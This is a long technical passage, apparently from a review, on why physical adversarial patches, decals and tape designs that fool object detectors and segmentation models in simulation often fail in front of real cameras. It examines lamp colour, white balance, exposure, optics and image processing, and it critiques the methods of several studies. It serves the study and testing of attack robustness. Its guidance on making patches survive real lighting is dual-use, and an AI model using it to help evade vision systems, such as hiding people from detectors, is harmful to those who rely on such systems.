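With the local patch, brighter light mostly had the opposite effect. These are YOLOv5's confidences with the patch in place, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

| Light in lux | Picture of a person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
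|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | not available |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 35 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 61 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |

The effect of brighter light depended on the object. The attack grew much stronger against the person and the bottle, changed little against the plant until the brightest settings, and nearly stopped working against the tennis racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patches clipped less because they had fewer bright spots, and they ask for more tests. Bright light may also have washed out some of the objects themselves. A confidence of 0.01 for a person might be partly due to overexposure. To rule this out, the table would need to include results for the objects without patches at each light level.

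### The colour of the lamp

Schack and colleagues emphasise an example in which they changed the lamp's hue. The detector reached a mAP of 0.40 on the physical scene under the coloured lamp and 0.14 on the best digital imitation, so the digital version overstated the attack. They describe this as a discrepancy of about 64%, the difference divided by the physical value.

That percentage doesn't measure how much of the attack's effect was lost, which would also require the mAP without a patch under the same light. If that baseline had been 0.80 in both settings, the patch would have lowered the mAP by 0.40 physically and 0.66 digitally, so 61% of the effect would have survived. If it had been 0.50, only 28% would have survived. The test also used one picture with six or seven objects, so each object found or missed changes the mAP by about 0.15, and the whole difference amounts to roughly two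 detections.

The digital imitation was weak too. A small neural network took a picture of the scene under coloured light and output four numbers (for brightness, contrast, hue and saturation), which software then applied to a picture taken in natural light. Schack and colleagues trained the network on 23 images, validated it on four and tested it on one. Its average squared error was 0.53. They had standardised the images to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error is in the same units, guessing the average value everywhere would have given an error of about 1, so the match left about half of the variation unexplained.

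More training images might not have helped much, because a change of hue in software is a different operation from a change of lamp. Software rotates all the hues by the same angle and leaves white and grey as they are. A lamp multiplies what each surface reflects, so it colours the white surfaces most visibly and can't brighten a channel in which a surface reflects almost nothing. Suppose a blue lamp has the strengths (0.2, 0.3, 1) and the camera makes no correction:

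| Surface | In white light | Hue rotated by 180° in software | Under the blue lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange square | (0.80, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.60, 0.80) | (0.38, 0.22, 0.20) |
| White paper | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.48, 0.58, 1) |

Software turns the square light blue on white paper, whereas the lamp turns it dark brown on blue paper. Brightness, contrast and saturation settings can reduce this mismatch for one colour, but they apply to the whole picture and can't remove it for all colours at once. Schack and colleagues conclude that colour transformations alone don't fully capture the effect of the lamp. Their evidence supports this for the four transformations they used, but they provide little evidence about software that multiplies linear values by the colour of the light, which is also a colour transformation and a much closer model of a lamp.

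The global patch may also have begun to lose its effect before the light reached the print. Schack and colleagues used the original file for their digital tests, and found that a photograph of the print had duller colours and softer edges than the file. But when they pasted in a simple imitation of the printed patch, it performed much like the original, so dull colours and soft edges alone probably don't account for the difference.

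Over the full range of hues, the printed global patch failed between about 200° and 300°, from blue to magenta, while the digital one showed only slight disturbances between 150° and 200°. Blue light could plausibly cause this failure because it leaves the red and green channels nearly dark, so a pattern that relies on differences in those channels appears almost entirely in shades of blue. Schack and colleagues propose instead that the detectors were trained on few red or violet images. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

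Schack and colleagues call the results for the local patch very similar, but it failed at partly different hues. It was weak below about 30° and above 300°, and against the plant it was strongest at 248°, in the middle of the range where the global patch failed. Confidence in the bottle was 0.35 at a hue of 42° and zero at 43°. A single degree of hue can't plausibly explain that drop, so something else about the lamp or the scene must have changed between the two settings. They say the lamp altered the brightness as well as the hue.

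Schack and colleagues report that they fixed the exposure time, but they never mention the camera's white balance. If it was automatic, the camera rescaled the colour channels differently at each setting to compensate for the colour of the lamp, and the results combine the effects of the lamp and this correction. Anyone repeating the experiment should fix the white balance and record it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the lamp or the camera made the patch fail.

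### Coloured tape on clothing

Clothing combines most of these difficulties because it bends, shades itself and turns with the wearer. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, an undated blog post by a researcher at the American technology contractor Two Six Technologies, describes two attempts to hide a person from an object detector with everyday materials. Both worked in simulation but failed in front of a camera.

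The first used duct tape in seven colours. A script placed simulated two-inch squares at fixed points on the body, and an optimiser picked the squares that mattered most and kept adding tape until the detector no longer found the person. The finished design needed about 70 squares. The researcher blames two flaws in the simulation. Every simulated square faced the camera, while real tape follows the contours of the body, and the simulation had no shadows, so its tape looked different from real tape out of direct light.

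For the second attempt, the researcher covered cardboard and face masks with tape, expecting that larger, stiff pieces would keep facing the camera. The pieces were hard to keep in place, and according to the post, wrong angles and lighting again ruined the attack. Stiff material solves only part of the problem, because a flat piece that turns 40° away from the lamp still loses nearly a quarter of its direct light.

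These first-hand accounts of real failures are anecdotal. The post shows test photographs but gives no success rates, and it doesn't vary one factor at a time. Its diagnosis is plausible, and the limits of a printer can't have caused the failures because tape involves no printing. But the post doesn't consider another likely cause, which is that the optimiser stopped as soon as the detector lost the person and so left hardly any margin for error. Photographing the same outfit in soft, even light would help to separate the explanations. If the attack still failed, shadows were not the main cause.

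Two Six Technologies presents the two failures as unsuccessful attempts that preceded a method in a forthcoming conference paper, for which the researcher took "a completely different route". The failures don't show that everyday materials are useless for such attacks.

### How much light matters and how well software imitates it

In simulation, light can look like a minor factor. Shrestha and colleagues rendered their vehicles at three times of day and at altitudes from 19 to 63 metres, and scored the decal with the printer's measured colours against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0:

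| Altitude | Success rate | Time of day | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 0.691 | Morning | 0.174 |
| 30–40 m | 0.182 | Midday | 0.118 |
| 40–50 m | 0.067 | Evening | 0.108 |
| 50–63 m | 0.036 | | |

Success fell by a factor of 19 from the lowest to the highest band, and by a factor of 1.6 between morning and evening. Shrestha and colleagues infer that viewing geometry, rather than illumination, was the main factor over the range they sampled.

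They are probably right about the order, but the two comparisons cover different viewing angles. The altitude figures come only from pictures taken almost straight down, where the decal worked best. The time-of-day figures cover all angles, and in about a third of those cases the camera was more than 40° from vertical, where at most 4% of attacks succeeded in any light. Including these cases makes the effect of light look smaller in percentage points. A fairer test would compare the three times of day at low altitude and from straight above.

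The order of the three times is also odd, because morning and evening have the highest and lowest rates but should be similar if the sun's height were decisive. The direction of the shadows may matter, or the three groups may contain different mixtures of viewpoints. With only three vehicles in the test, chance is also a plausible explanation.

Shrestha and colleagues had randomly varied the illumination and gloss while optimising the decal. Training under many kinds of light should make an attack less sensitive to lighting, so the small effect here is partly due to their method. A decal optimised under one fixed light might be less tolerant. All the pictures also show clear weather, and the rendered light may not closely resemble real sunlight.

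A factor can strongly affect an attack's success and still be easy to simulate. Suppose a decal succeeds in 69% of cases at low altitude and 4% at high altitude, both in simulation and when built. Altitude then has a large effect on the attack but contributes nothing to the gap between digital and physical results. Now suppose the simulated success rates at three times of day are 17%, 12% and 11%, while the built decal's rate is 4% at all three because real vinyl reflects the sky and the rendered vinyl doesn't. Time of day has little effect in either setting, but the simulation overestimates the success rate by 7 to 13 percentage points.

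Schack and colleagues come closer to measuring both a factor's influence and how accurately the simulation predicts it, since they varied the same factors in the room and in software. Rotation strongly influenced the global patch, and the digital test predicted the angles at which it would fail. When they varied the lamp's hue, the digital test predicted neither the range in which the patch failed nor how badly it failed. Shrestha and colleagues' table reports only influence, and only within the simulation. Their photographs of printed decals under three kinds of lighting could in principle have tested the simulation's accuracy. But the decals never succeeded within the simulated altitude range, so the photographs can't show whether the rendered light was accurate.

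## How camera white balance shifts colours

A person who carries the cup from a window to a kitchen lamp still sees an orange square on it, although the lamp gives off far less blue light than the window did. This effect, called colour constancy, occurs because the eye's receptors become less sensitive to the part of the spectrum that dominates, and the brain uses the rest of the scene to judge the colour of the light. The compensation is incomplete, but white paper looks more or less white in both places.

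A sensor's readings change with the light. In the earlier example, a warm lamp with the strengths (1, 0.6, 0.3) changed the orange square's reading from (0.604, 0.133, 0.033) to (0.604, 0.080, 0.010). If one such square lies by the window and another under the lamp, an observer can see them as the same colour even though their blue readings differ by a factor of about three. Conversely, two areas of a photograph can hold identical values but look different because one seems to lie in shadow. Comparing a print with the screen by eye is therefore a poor test of what a model will receive.

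*What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) explains that cameras use white balance to imitate the human ability to see an object's colour as roughly constant under different lighting. When white balance works, it brings the recorded colour back towards the one in the digital file, which narrows the gap between digital and physical tests.

### From the sensor reading to a balanced colour

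The camera estimates the colour of the light and multiplies each channel by a gain chosen to make a white surface come out neutral. Most cameras keep the green gain at 1, so for the warm lamp the red gain is 0.6/1 = 0.6 and the blue gain is 0.6/0.3 = 2. These gains turn the orange reading into (0.362, 0.080, 0.020), which is the colour it would have in white light, at 60% of the brightness. A longer exposure can restore the lost brightness.

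Kinoshita and Kiya (2021), in *Self-Supervised Intrinsic Image Decomposition Network Considering Reflectance Consistency*, give a more general formula for a pixel I:

I″ = M⁻¹ · diag(α, β, γ) · M · I

The matrix M converts the pixel to another colour space, the gains α, β and γ scale its three channels there, and the inverse matrix converts it back. If M leaves the pixel unchanged, the formula reduces to the plain scaling above.

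A further colour matrix then translates the camera's channels into standard red, green and blue, because the filters on the sensor don't match those of the sRGB standard. Each output channel becomes a mixture of all three inputs, for example

R′ = 1.6R − 0.4G − 0.2B

The coefficients in each row of the matrix add up to 1, so a neutral grey stays neutral. But the matrix can enlarge an earlier white balance error. If the red gain is 10% too low, a grey of 0.30 enters the matrix as (0.27, 0.30, 0.30) and leaves it with a red value of 0.252, which is 16% too low.

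Even with a perfect estimate of the light, white balance can't restore every colour, because it applies one gain to each of the three colour channels, while a full correction would have to vary by wavelength. For example, the print and tape described earlier have red-channel values of 0.64 and 0.56 in even light, and 0.81 and 0.63 under the LED lamp. A red gain of 0.79 returns the print to 0.64 but brings the tape to 0.50 instead of 0.56.

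### How a camera estimates the light

A white surface in orange light and an orange surface in white light can give the same camera reading, so estimating the colour of the light requires some assumption about the scene.

The grey-world method assumes that the surfaces in a picture average out to grey, so it takes the picture's average colour as the colour of the light. This works fairly well for a cluttered room but badly for a lawn, where it treats the green of the grass as the colour of the light and shifts the picture towards magenta.

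Brightest-patch methods take the highest reading in each channel and assume it comes from something white. A glossy highlight makes the estimate more accurate because it has the colour of the lamp, but if the sensor clips, the highlight reads (1, 1, 1) under any lamp. Fluorescent tape can also break the assumption. If white paper reads 0.80 in every channel and the tape reads 0.95 in red, the method lowers red by 16% across the picture.

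Learned estimators are models fitted to photographs in which the colour of the light is known, usually from a grey card or colour chart in the scene. They can use shapes, typical surfaces and combinations of colours as well as averages. Sensors have different colour filters, so an estimator fitted to one camera may do badly on another. Two chapters of Afifi's *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing* (2021) cover estimators that do not depend on the sensor. Researchers usually score all these methods by treating the estimated and true light colours as vectors of red, green and blue values and measuring the angle between them.

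### When the placement misleads the estimate

Suppose a scene in white light consists of grey surfaces at 0.30, and somebody covers 20% of the picture with a red area that reads (0.60, 0.10, 0.10). The average becomes

0.2 × (0.60, 0.10, 0.10) + 0.8 × (0.30, 0.30, 0.30) = (0.36, 0.26, 0.26)

Grey-world estimates the light in this scene as pinkish, 9° from the true white. It multiplies red by 0.26/0.36 = 0.72 and leaves green and blue unchanged. The red area becomes (0.43, 0.10, 0.10), and every grey surface becomes (0.22, 0.30, 0.30). In the finished file, the grey's red value falls from 0.58 to 0.50, which gives the background a cyan tint with a colour difference (ΔE00) of about 9.

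A digital test that pastes the red area into a finished photograph leaves out the colour shift that white balance would cause in the wall, the table and the object the detector is supposed to find. To include this shift, software would have to insert the red area into the linear sensor values and then run white balance on the complete image.

The shift depends strongly on how much of the picture the coloured area fills. A red area filling 5% of the picture would give a red gain of 0.92, and one filling 1% would give 0.98. A seven-centimetre square half a metre from a camera with a 60° field of view fills about 2%, so our orange square would lower red by only 3%. A wrapped car, a patterned shirt or a sign seen from close up can fill much more. The mix of colours also matters, since a large pattern with equal amounts of red, green and blue averages to grey and does not change the gains.

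Real cameras use more cautious estimators, which may give less weight to vivid colours, compare several regions of the picture, or accept only estimates that resemble daylight and common lamps. Few lamps are as pink as (0.36, 0.26, 0.26), so such a camera would probably correct much less strongly than a factor of 0.72. An orange area is harder to rule out because it moves the average closer to the colour of a warm bulb. Manufacturers rarely publish their methods, so a tester usually has to photograph a grey card beside the placement to measure a particular camera's error.

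White balance also complicates the choice of control. A red adversarial patch shifts the grey-world gains, but a white square of the same size does not, so part of the difference between their results may come from the tint over the whole picture rather than from the patch's pattern. The patch does cause that tint on this camera, but the tint would disappear on a camera with fixed settings. Shuffling the patch's pixels gives a control with the same average colour and therefore the same grey-world gains. Comparing the patch with this control isolates the effect of how the colours are arranged.

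### Mixed and strongly coloured light

Ordinary white balance applies one set of gains to the whole picture. Suppose a grey room has white daylight on the left half and the warm lamp (1, 0.6, 0.3) on the right. The light averages (1, 0.8, 0.65) across the room, so the grey-world method gives gains of (0.8, 1, 1.23). Grey surfaces at 0.30 then come out bluish on the left, at (0.24, 0.30, 0.37), and brown on the right, at (0.24, 0.18, 0.11). No single set of gains makes both halves neutral. A cup carried from one side to the other changes colour in the picture even if the camera's settings stay the same. Afifi's thesis lists colour constancy under several lights among its directions for future research.

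White balance may not fully correct for a strongly coloured lamp. Under a blue lamp of (0.2, 0.3, 1), the right gains would be (1.5, 1, 0.3). An estimator limited to ordinary lights may instead choose gains close to those for the open shade in the earlier example, (1.33, 1, 0.67). White paper then comes out at (0.27, 0.30, 0.67), which is still plainly blue. If a lamp emits almost nothing in one channel, a high gain in that channel mostly amplifies noise.

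White-balance software can correct a colour cast too much or too little. In examples from *CHROMA-MILL* (2026), a study of photographs taken in dim coloured light, three existing processing chains overcorrected for two blended lamp colours, giving white surfaces the opposite tint. The same three undercorrected for pure blue light and left a deep blue cast. These examples are three selected pictures processed with research software, so they don't show how often cameras make either mistake.

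Undercorrection might help explain why the printed global patch in Schack and colleagues' lamp experiment failed under light from blue to magenta. They also found that YOLOv3 performed consistently under all lamp colours in the room, but its performance fluctuated when software changed the hue. If the webcam's white balance was automatic, it may have removed much of the tint for most lamp colours but too little for blue and magenta. Alternatively, the detector may be less affected by real coloured light than by rotated hues.

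### What wrong white balance costs a classifier

Afifi and Brown measured how white-balance errors affect image classifiers, without any adversarial patch. They emulated the errors because a direct test needed a large labelled collection of badly balanced photographs, and none existed.

The researchers started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and rendered up to ten further versions of each from the same sensor data, combining five colour temperatures, from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, with two photo styles. (Colour temperature describes light by the temperature of a glowing body of the same colour, so low values mean orange light and high values mean blue.) For each version, they fitted a 3-by-9 matrix that maps the correct colours to the altered ones. Its inputs are R, G and B, their squares and their pairwise products. The extra terms are necessary because cameras apply several nonlinear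 adjustments after white balance, so simply scaling the colours of the finished picture can't reproduce the result.

To alter a new picture, the software finds the 25 photographs with the most similar distributions of colour, averages their matrices with more weight on the closest matches, and applies the result. This produced 491,010 altered pictures from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Six classifiers trained on the original ImageNet pictures lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first answer is right. VGG-19 lost the least and AlexNet the most. Two segmentation models lost only 2 to 3 points of overlap with the correct regions.

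The average includes mild errors as well as severe ones, so the worst settings probably lower accuracy by more than 11 points. But the emulated errors may be larger than those real cameras make. Afifi and Brown also collected 518 raw files, which hold the sensor readings before white balance, and rendered them with various settings in Adobe's software. On the resulting 15,098 pictures, SmallNet's accuracy fell by 6.3 points and AlexNet's by 5.8, compared with 14.4 and 13.6 points on emulated errors. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but it favours the smaller figures as an estimate for real cameras.

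Their two remedies are to correct the white balance of a picture before the model receives it, and to train the model on pictures with emulated errors. The table shows accuracy on the pictures rendered from raw files:

| Test pictures and model | SmallNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic white balance, ordinary model | 46.7% | 79.2% |
| Varied white balance, ordinary model | 40.4% | 73.4% |
| Varied, then corrected, ordinary model | 46.1% | 77.2% |
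| Varied, then corrected, model trained on corrected pictures | 49.2% | 78.4% |
| Varied, model trained with emulated errors | 49.6% | 78.8% |

Correcting the white balance and training with emulated white-balance errors both recovered most of AlexNet's lost accuracy, and training did slightly better. The correction used a nonlinear method that Afifi and Brown had helped develop. Plain grey-world scaling gave inadequate results on images the camera had already processed.

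The better remedy depends on the model's task. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) tested models that estimate the light in a scene, using photographs of the same scenes at several white-balance settings. Correction at test time improved colour accuracy the most, while training on altered colours made it worse, since a model that has to output colours can't ignore them.

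Training on random hues can also make a robot worse at tasks that depend on colour. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a robot-control model on images altered at random, including shifts to any hue. In ordinary light, its success rate in a task with red and blue balls was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% for a model without this training. A version trained with varied saturation and brightness but fixed hues reached 95.0%. Emulated white-balance errors are less drastic than random hue shifts because they are limited to changes that a camera can produce.

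### Newer models

The classifiers Afifi and Brown tested date from 2012 to 2015, so their figures don't apply directly to current systems. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested two recent open models that answer questions about pictures. They shifted the white balance of illustrated physics questions by 1,000 to 3,000 kelvin and counted how often the answer changed, whether or not the original answer was right.

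The answer changed for 44.3% of the questions with Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.6% with Gemma-3-12B. These rates are much higher than the chance that one badly balanced picture changes the answer, because the researchers tried up to 15 random shifts before classing a question as stable. If the shifts act independently, an average chance as low as 4% per shift for Qwen and 6% for Gemma could produce these rates. The true averages may be much higher, since some questions are probably far more sensitive than others.

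Colour may not be the main cause of the changed answers. Mild changes in exposure altered 42.7% of Qwen's answers and repeated JPEG compression altered 43.6%, both close to the rate for white balance. Gemma's three rates were also close together. Both models write out several steps of reasoning before answering, and any small disturbance can change those steps. An object detector works differently, so these rates are weak evidence of whether it would miss a cup.

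In tests that varied exposure but not white balance, Jung and colleagues also found that two leading commercial models changed their answers, GPT-5.5 on 9.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%.

### Locked and automatic settings in patch tests

A camera with automatic white balance keeps updating its estimate, usually gradually so that video doesn't flicker. If the red area enters the view and the correct grey-world gain changes from 1 to 0.72, a camera that closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each frame reaches a gain of 0.82 after 10 frames and 0.73 after 30 frames, about a second of video. During that second, the colours that reach the model change even though the print and the light stay the same. A sign could cause a similar drift as it fills more of the view from an approaching car.

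Small drifts in the gains can also inflate measures of how much a scene changes. A 1% change in one gain moves a mid-grey file value by about 0.7 steps on a scale of 255, enough to alter roughly two thirds of such pixels. Biton and colleagues attribute the differences between their successive pictures to environmental noise, but they didn't separate this noise from the effects of the camera's settings. The share of pixels that changed ranged from 68% in one pair of iPhone pictures to 90% with the ZED2i stereo camera. Drift in the gains could explain some of those changes, but not the largest differences at single pixels, which were between 33 and 125 steps.

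Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, avoided drift by fixing white balance, exposure and focus. They placed printed patches on a clear plastic sheet in front of a green vase and lit the scene with either a halogen or an LED bulb. A plain white square served as a control. For each arrangement, they ran the detector YOLOv2 on 500 frames. With the vase 5 to 20 inches behind the sheet, their counts give these shares of frames in which the detector found it:

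| In front of the vase | Halogen | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% | 100% |
| White square | 20.4% | 64.2% |
| Patch optimised on two image collections | 5.7% | 43.8% |
| Patch optimised on ImageNet | 5.2% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet patch against objectness only | 34.8% | 75.7% |

The table leaves out the vase's closest position, one inch behind the sheet, where the detector often missed it without any patch.

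Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had expected the patches to hide the vase better under the LED, but all of them hid it less well. Switching from the halogen bulb to the LED raised detection by 38 to 42 points with the optimised patches and by 44 points with the white square. Since the square has no pattern to disturb, altered patch colours can't be the main reason. The effect of the patterns, measured against the white square, changed much less. The first patch lowered detection by 15 points under the halogen bulb and 20 under the LED, and the second by 15 and 17. The third hid the vase less well than the white square under both bulbs. The LED was also brighter, so with a fixed exposure both brightness and colour changed. Each patch was tested in only eight arrangements per bulb, and the 500 frames of each arrangement were nearly identical.

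Watanabe and colleagues, by contrast, left automatic exposure and white balance on throughout their physical tests, as most users would. They attacked the robot with a coloured spotlight instead of a patch. The model trained with fixed hues succeeded in 95.0% of trials with the balls in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight. They did not repeat the tests with locked settings, so it is unclear how much of the spotlight's colour the cameras had already removed.

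Locked white balance shows the effects of the print and the light, provided that the tester sets it on a grey card in the test light. A setting left over from another lamp would tint every picture. Automatic white balance shows what a deployed camera of that type would produce, including any colour shift that the print's placement causes. A thorough test uses both settings and keeps the gains that the camera applied, which raw files normally record.

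There seems to be no published experiment that varies white balance alone while a printed adversarial patch stays in the scene. The link between white-balance errors and failed patches is therefore a reasonable inference from how cameras work and from tests without patches, but the effect could be small for finely detailed patterns. A red gain of 0.72 shrinks the differences between encoded red values by about 13%. By the earlier argument about fading, such a pattern would lose at most about 13% of its effect, not counting the effect of any change in the object and background.

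*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) reports that a patch kept almost the same success rate after a "color transfer" that added the same number to all three channels. This shows that the patch tolerates a change in brightness, but doesn't test a change in the balance between the channels. Adding the same number to each channel would turn the orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) into, for example, (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), whereas a red gain of 0.72 would turn it into (0.69, 0.40, 0.20).

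The missing experiment would be easy to run. A tester could photograph a cup with a printed patch, with a shuffled version of the patch as a control, and with no patch. They could save the raw files and render each one at several colour temperatures, as Afifi and Brown did for scenes without patches. The light, print, position and sensor noise would be the same in every version of a picture, so if the detector found the cup in one version and missed it in another, white balance would have to be the cause.

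## Exposure, optics and image processing in the camera

Rendering one raw file at several white-balance settings changes only the white balance. Switching to another camera also changes the lens, the sensor and the other processing steps, each of which can alter a coloured pattern. Software can undo some of these changes if the tester knows the camera's settings, but others permanently destroy information.

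Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, describe the value of one raw pixel as

value = b + n_q + κ · min(e_s, n_d + n_I + Σ e(λ))

Light of each wavelength λ that gets through the lens and the pixel's colour filter frees e(λ) electrons. The electronics add noise n_d, and heat adds a few more electrons, n_I. The pixel holds at most e_s electrons and loses any excess. The sensor multiplies what remains by a gain κ, adds a black level b and rounds the result, which introduces a small error n_q. Software can subtract b, divide by κ and reduce noise by averaging, but it can't recover the electrons lost above e_s.

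### Blur, colour fringes and flare

Even a well-focused lens spreads the light from each point, usually more in the corners of the picture than in the middle. If the spread follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 95% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep only 29%. The same blur changes a plain orange square only along its border. Software can restore the finer stripes by multiplying their contrast by 3.4, but this also multiplies the noise, and it can't restore stripes that have faded below the noise.

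Lenses also bend short wavelengths more than long ones, so the red, green and blue images can differ slightly in size. A difference of 0.1% shifts red against green by one pixel 1,000 pixels from the centre, which puts a coloured fringe on sharp edges there. Rescaling the channels removes most of this fringe, but it doesn't help where one colour is out of focus and another is sharp.

Flare is stray light from a lamp or window that scatters inside the lens. If it adds 0.05 to each linear channel, the orange changes from (0.80, 0.40, 0.20) to (0.83, 0.46, 0.32) in the finished file. Matte film won't prevent flare, even though it looks like gloss on the sticker. If the flare is even across the image, a tester can measure it on something black in the scene and subtract it.

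### The sampling limit

The size of a pixel sets a limit that no lens can improve. For a pattern with R elements (texels) along a side of s metres, photographed so that one pixel covers g metres, Shrestha and colleagues calculate the number of texels per pixel as

ρ = R·g / s

Shrestha and colleagues use a decal 256 texels and 2.0 metres across, imaged at 0.056 metres per pixel, so ρ is 7.17 texels per pixel. The decal covers about 36 by 36 pixels, which leaves roughly 1,300 pixels to represent 65,536 texels. The sensor averages away anything much finer than a pixel. Each light or dark stripe needs to be at least one pixel wide, so stripes narrower than about seven texels can't be reproduced correctly. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern by a corresponding amount during optimisation so that it doesn't depend on detail the camera can't record.

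The virtual camera has a focal length of 711 pixels, so ρ rises from 3.6 at a height of 20 metres to 10.8 at 60 metres. This is consistent with the fall in simulated success at greater heights. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the decline comes from the optimised pattern. But the vehicle also shrinks in the picture, which may change how the model responds to it, so lost detail may not be the only cause.

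*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* also reports that changes of scale weaken patches, and proposes building them from superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that the optimiser treats as units. Coarser patterns give the optimiser somewhat less freedom but remain effective at longer distances.

Detail beyond the limit sometimes produces false patterns instead of averaging out. Suppose black and white stripes repeat every 2.2 pixels. The full sensor can just record them, but on the usual sensor only every second pixel along a row has a red filter. Each red sample falls slightly earlier in the repeat than the one before, so the red samples form a false wave 22 pixels long. The result is broad bands of colour across the stripes, called moiré. Software can suppress the bands, but it can't reliably distinguish them from bands that were really in the scene.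 Fine weaves and the pixel grid of a screen can both cause moiré, which matters for tests that display patches on screens instead of printing them.

### Clipping and noise

Overexposure changes hue as well as brightness, because the channels reach their maximum at different exposures. The orange square has linear values of (0.604, 0.133, 0.033). At four times the correct exposure, red clips and the final colour is (1, 0.76, 0.40), a light orange. At eight times, green clips too, and the square becomes pale yellow, at (1, 1, 0.55). Darkening the picture afterwards only gives a darker yellow, because the clipped pixels no longer show whether the surface was orange or yellow. This loss probably contributed to the failure of Schack and colleagues' global patch in overexposed photographs.

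A shorter exposure keeps bright colours from saturating but leaves dark ones noisy. Light arrives in separate photons, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N between pictures. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the electronics add noise of 5 electrons. The square's blue channel collects 330 electrons, with total noise of about 19, or 6%. In a sixteenth of the light, it collects 21, with noise of about 7, or 33%. Averaging 100 pixels reduces this to about 3%, which works for a plain square but not for a pattern whose colour changes at every pixel.

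With automatic exposure, as with automatic white balance, adding a patch to a scene can change how the camera records the rest of it. A large white patch makes the camera darken everything, including the object that the detector should find. Shrestha and colleagues intended each pair of photographs of their model vehicles to share the same automatic exposure. The decal could have changed that exposure, though probably not by much if it filled a small part of the picture.

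A long exposure in dim light also blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which is nearly two pixels in the example above. The rendered pictures do not have this blur because the virtual camera is stationary.

### From raw values to a finished picture

Each pixel of an ordinary sensor measures only one of the three colours, and demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row alternates between red and green filters, with black to the left of an edge and white to the right. The last black pixel has a red filter and reads 0, and the first white pixel has a green filter and reads 1. If the software fills each gap with the average of the two neighbours, the black pixel gets a green value of 0.5 and the white pixel gets a red value of 0.5, so both look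 greenish. If the edge moves by one pixel, the fringe turns reddish. Better methods detect edges first, and a tester who has the raw file can try several. None of them can recover the colours that the sensor did not measure.

Noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels that have similar values. If the noise is five steps on a scale of 255, the software has to treat differences of that size as noise, so it also removes a faint pattern of four steps. A patch with differences of 100 steps mostly survives.

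Sharpening exaggerates the difference between the picture and a blurred copy of it. An edge between pixel values of 0.40 and 0.60 might become one between 0.35 and 0.65. This can strengthen a pattern that the lens weakened, but it can't recover detail that the sensor missed. Software can approximately reverse sharpening if no values have clipped.

The tone curve then adjusts contrast. A typical S-shaped curve, 3v² − 2v³, turns the encoded orange (0.80, 0.40, 0.20) into (0.90, 0.35, 0.10), which is more vivid and may offset some of the fading from the printer. A known curve is easy to invert, apart from rounding errors. Phones often use different curves in different parts of a picture, so no single inverse works for the whole picture.

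JPEG compression separates brightness from colour and often stores colour at half the resolution in each direction. It then rounds off fine detail within blocks of eight by eight pixels, and later processing cannot restore what this removes. A fine pattern of red and green at equal brightness can therefore lose much more contrast than one of black and white.

Zhang and colleagues use the camera's processing as a defence. One network estimates the raw data behind a suspicious picture. A second network and a conventional processor each turn that estimate back into a picture, and the software blends the two. They report that this works better than earlier methods of cleaning the input. But the method targets small changes added to image files. A printed patch is part of the scene, so a faithful estimate of the raw data would contain the patch too.

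### Counting the pixels that changed

Biton and colleagues compared three patches pasted in digitally with photographs of the same patches as stickers. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, which they present as evidence of colour errors from printing. Yet 78.26% also differed between repeated photographs of an unchanged scene. These are the averages for each camera, with the largest difference at any one pixel on a scale of 255:

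| Camera | Pixels changed, file to print | Pixels changed, repeated photos | Largest change, file to print | Largest change, repeated photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZED2i | 99.4% | 89.5% | 214 | 72 |
| iPhone 16 | 99.2% | 73.6% | 212 | 49 |
| YI dash camera | 99.4% | 71.7% | 237 | 103 |

Of the cameras compared, the dash camera had the fewest pixels that differed between repeated photographs, but the largest single changes. Strong noise reduction or compression might explain this, since both keep flat areas constant.

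Counting changed pixels gives a difference of one step the same weight as a difference of 200. If each colour value varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.36 steps, 78% of pixels will differ in at least one channel between two photographs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 steps, which nobody would notice, the share is already 99%. Errors in the printer's colours can then barely raise the count, whether they are slight or severe. A smaller error can even score higher than a larger one. An orange square that is one step too red everywhere scores 100%, while a square that is half perfect and half blue scores 50%.

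The largest single change is no better a measure, because misaligned edges affect it. Biton and colleagues also report L2 distances, which averaged 14,218 between file and print and 8,264 between repeated photographs. The distances reflect the size of the errors, but they also grow with the number of pixels and mix colour errors with misalignment and noise.

To measure the colour error, a tester should average the pixels in each flat area of the print before comparing it with the file. Averaging 1,000 pixels with independent noise of three steps leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1 steps. The colour difference (ΔE00) between that average and the file colour then comes almost entirely from the print, the light and the camera's processing.

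### One pattern behind two image processors

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that the same pattern can fool a model behind one image signal processor (ISP) but not behind another. They displayed 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a monitor and captured them with an industrial camera on a tripod. They sent the raw images through two hardware ISPs (the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2) and two simple software ISPs, and fed the results from all four to the same ResNet-101 classifier.

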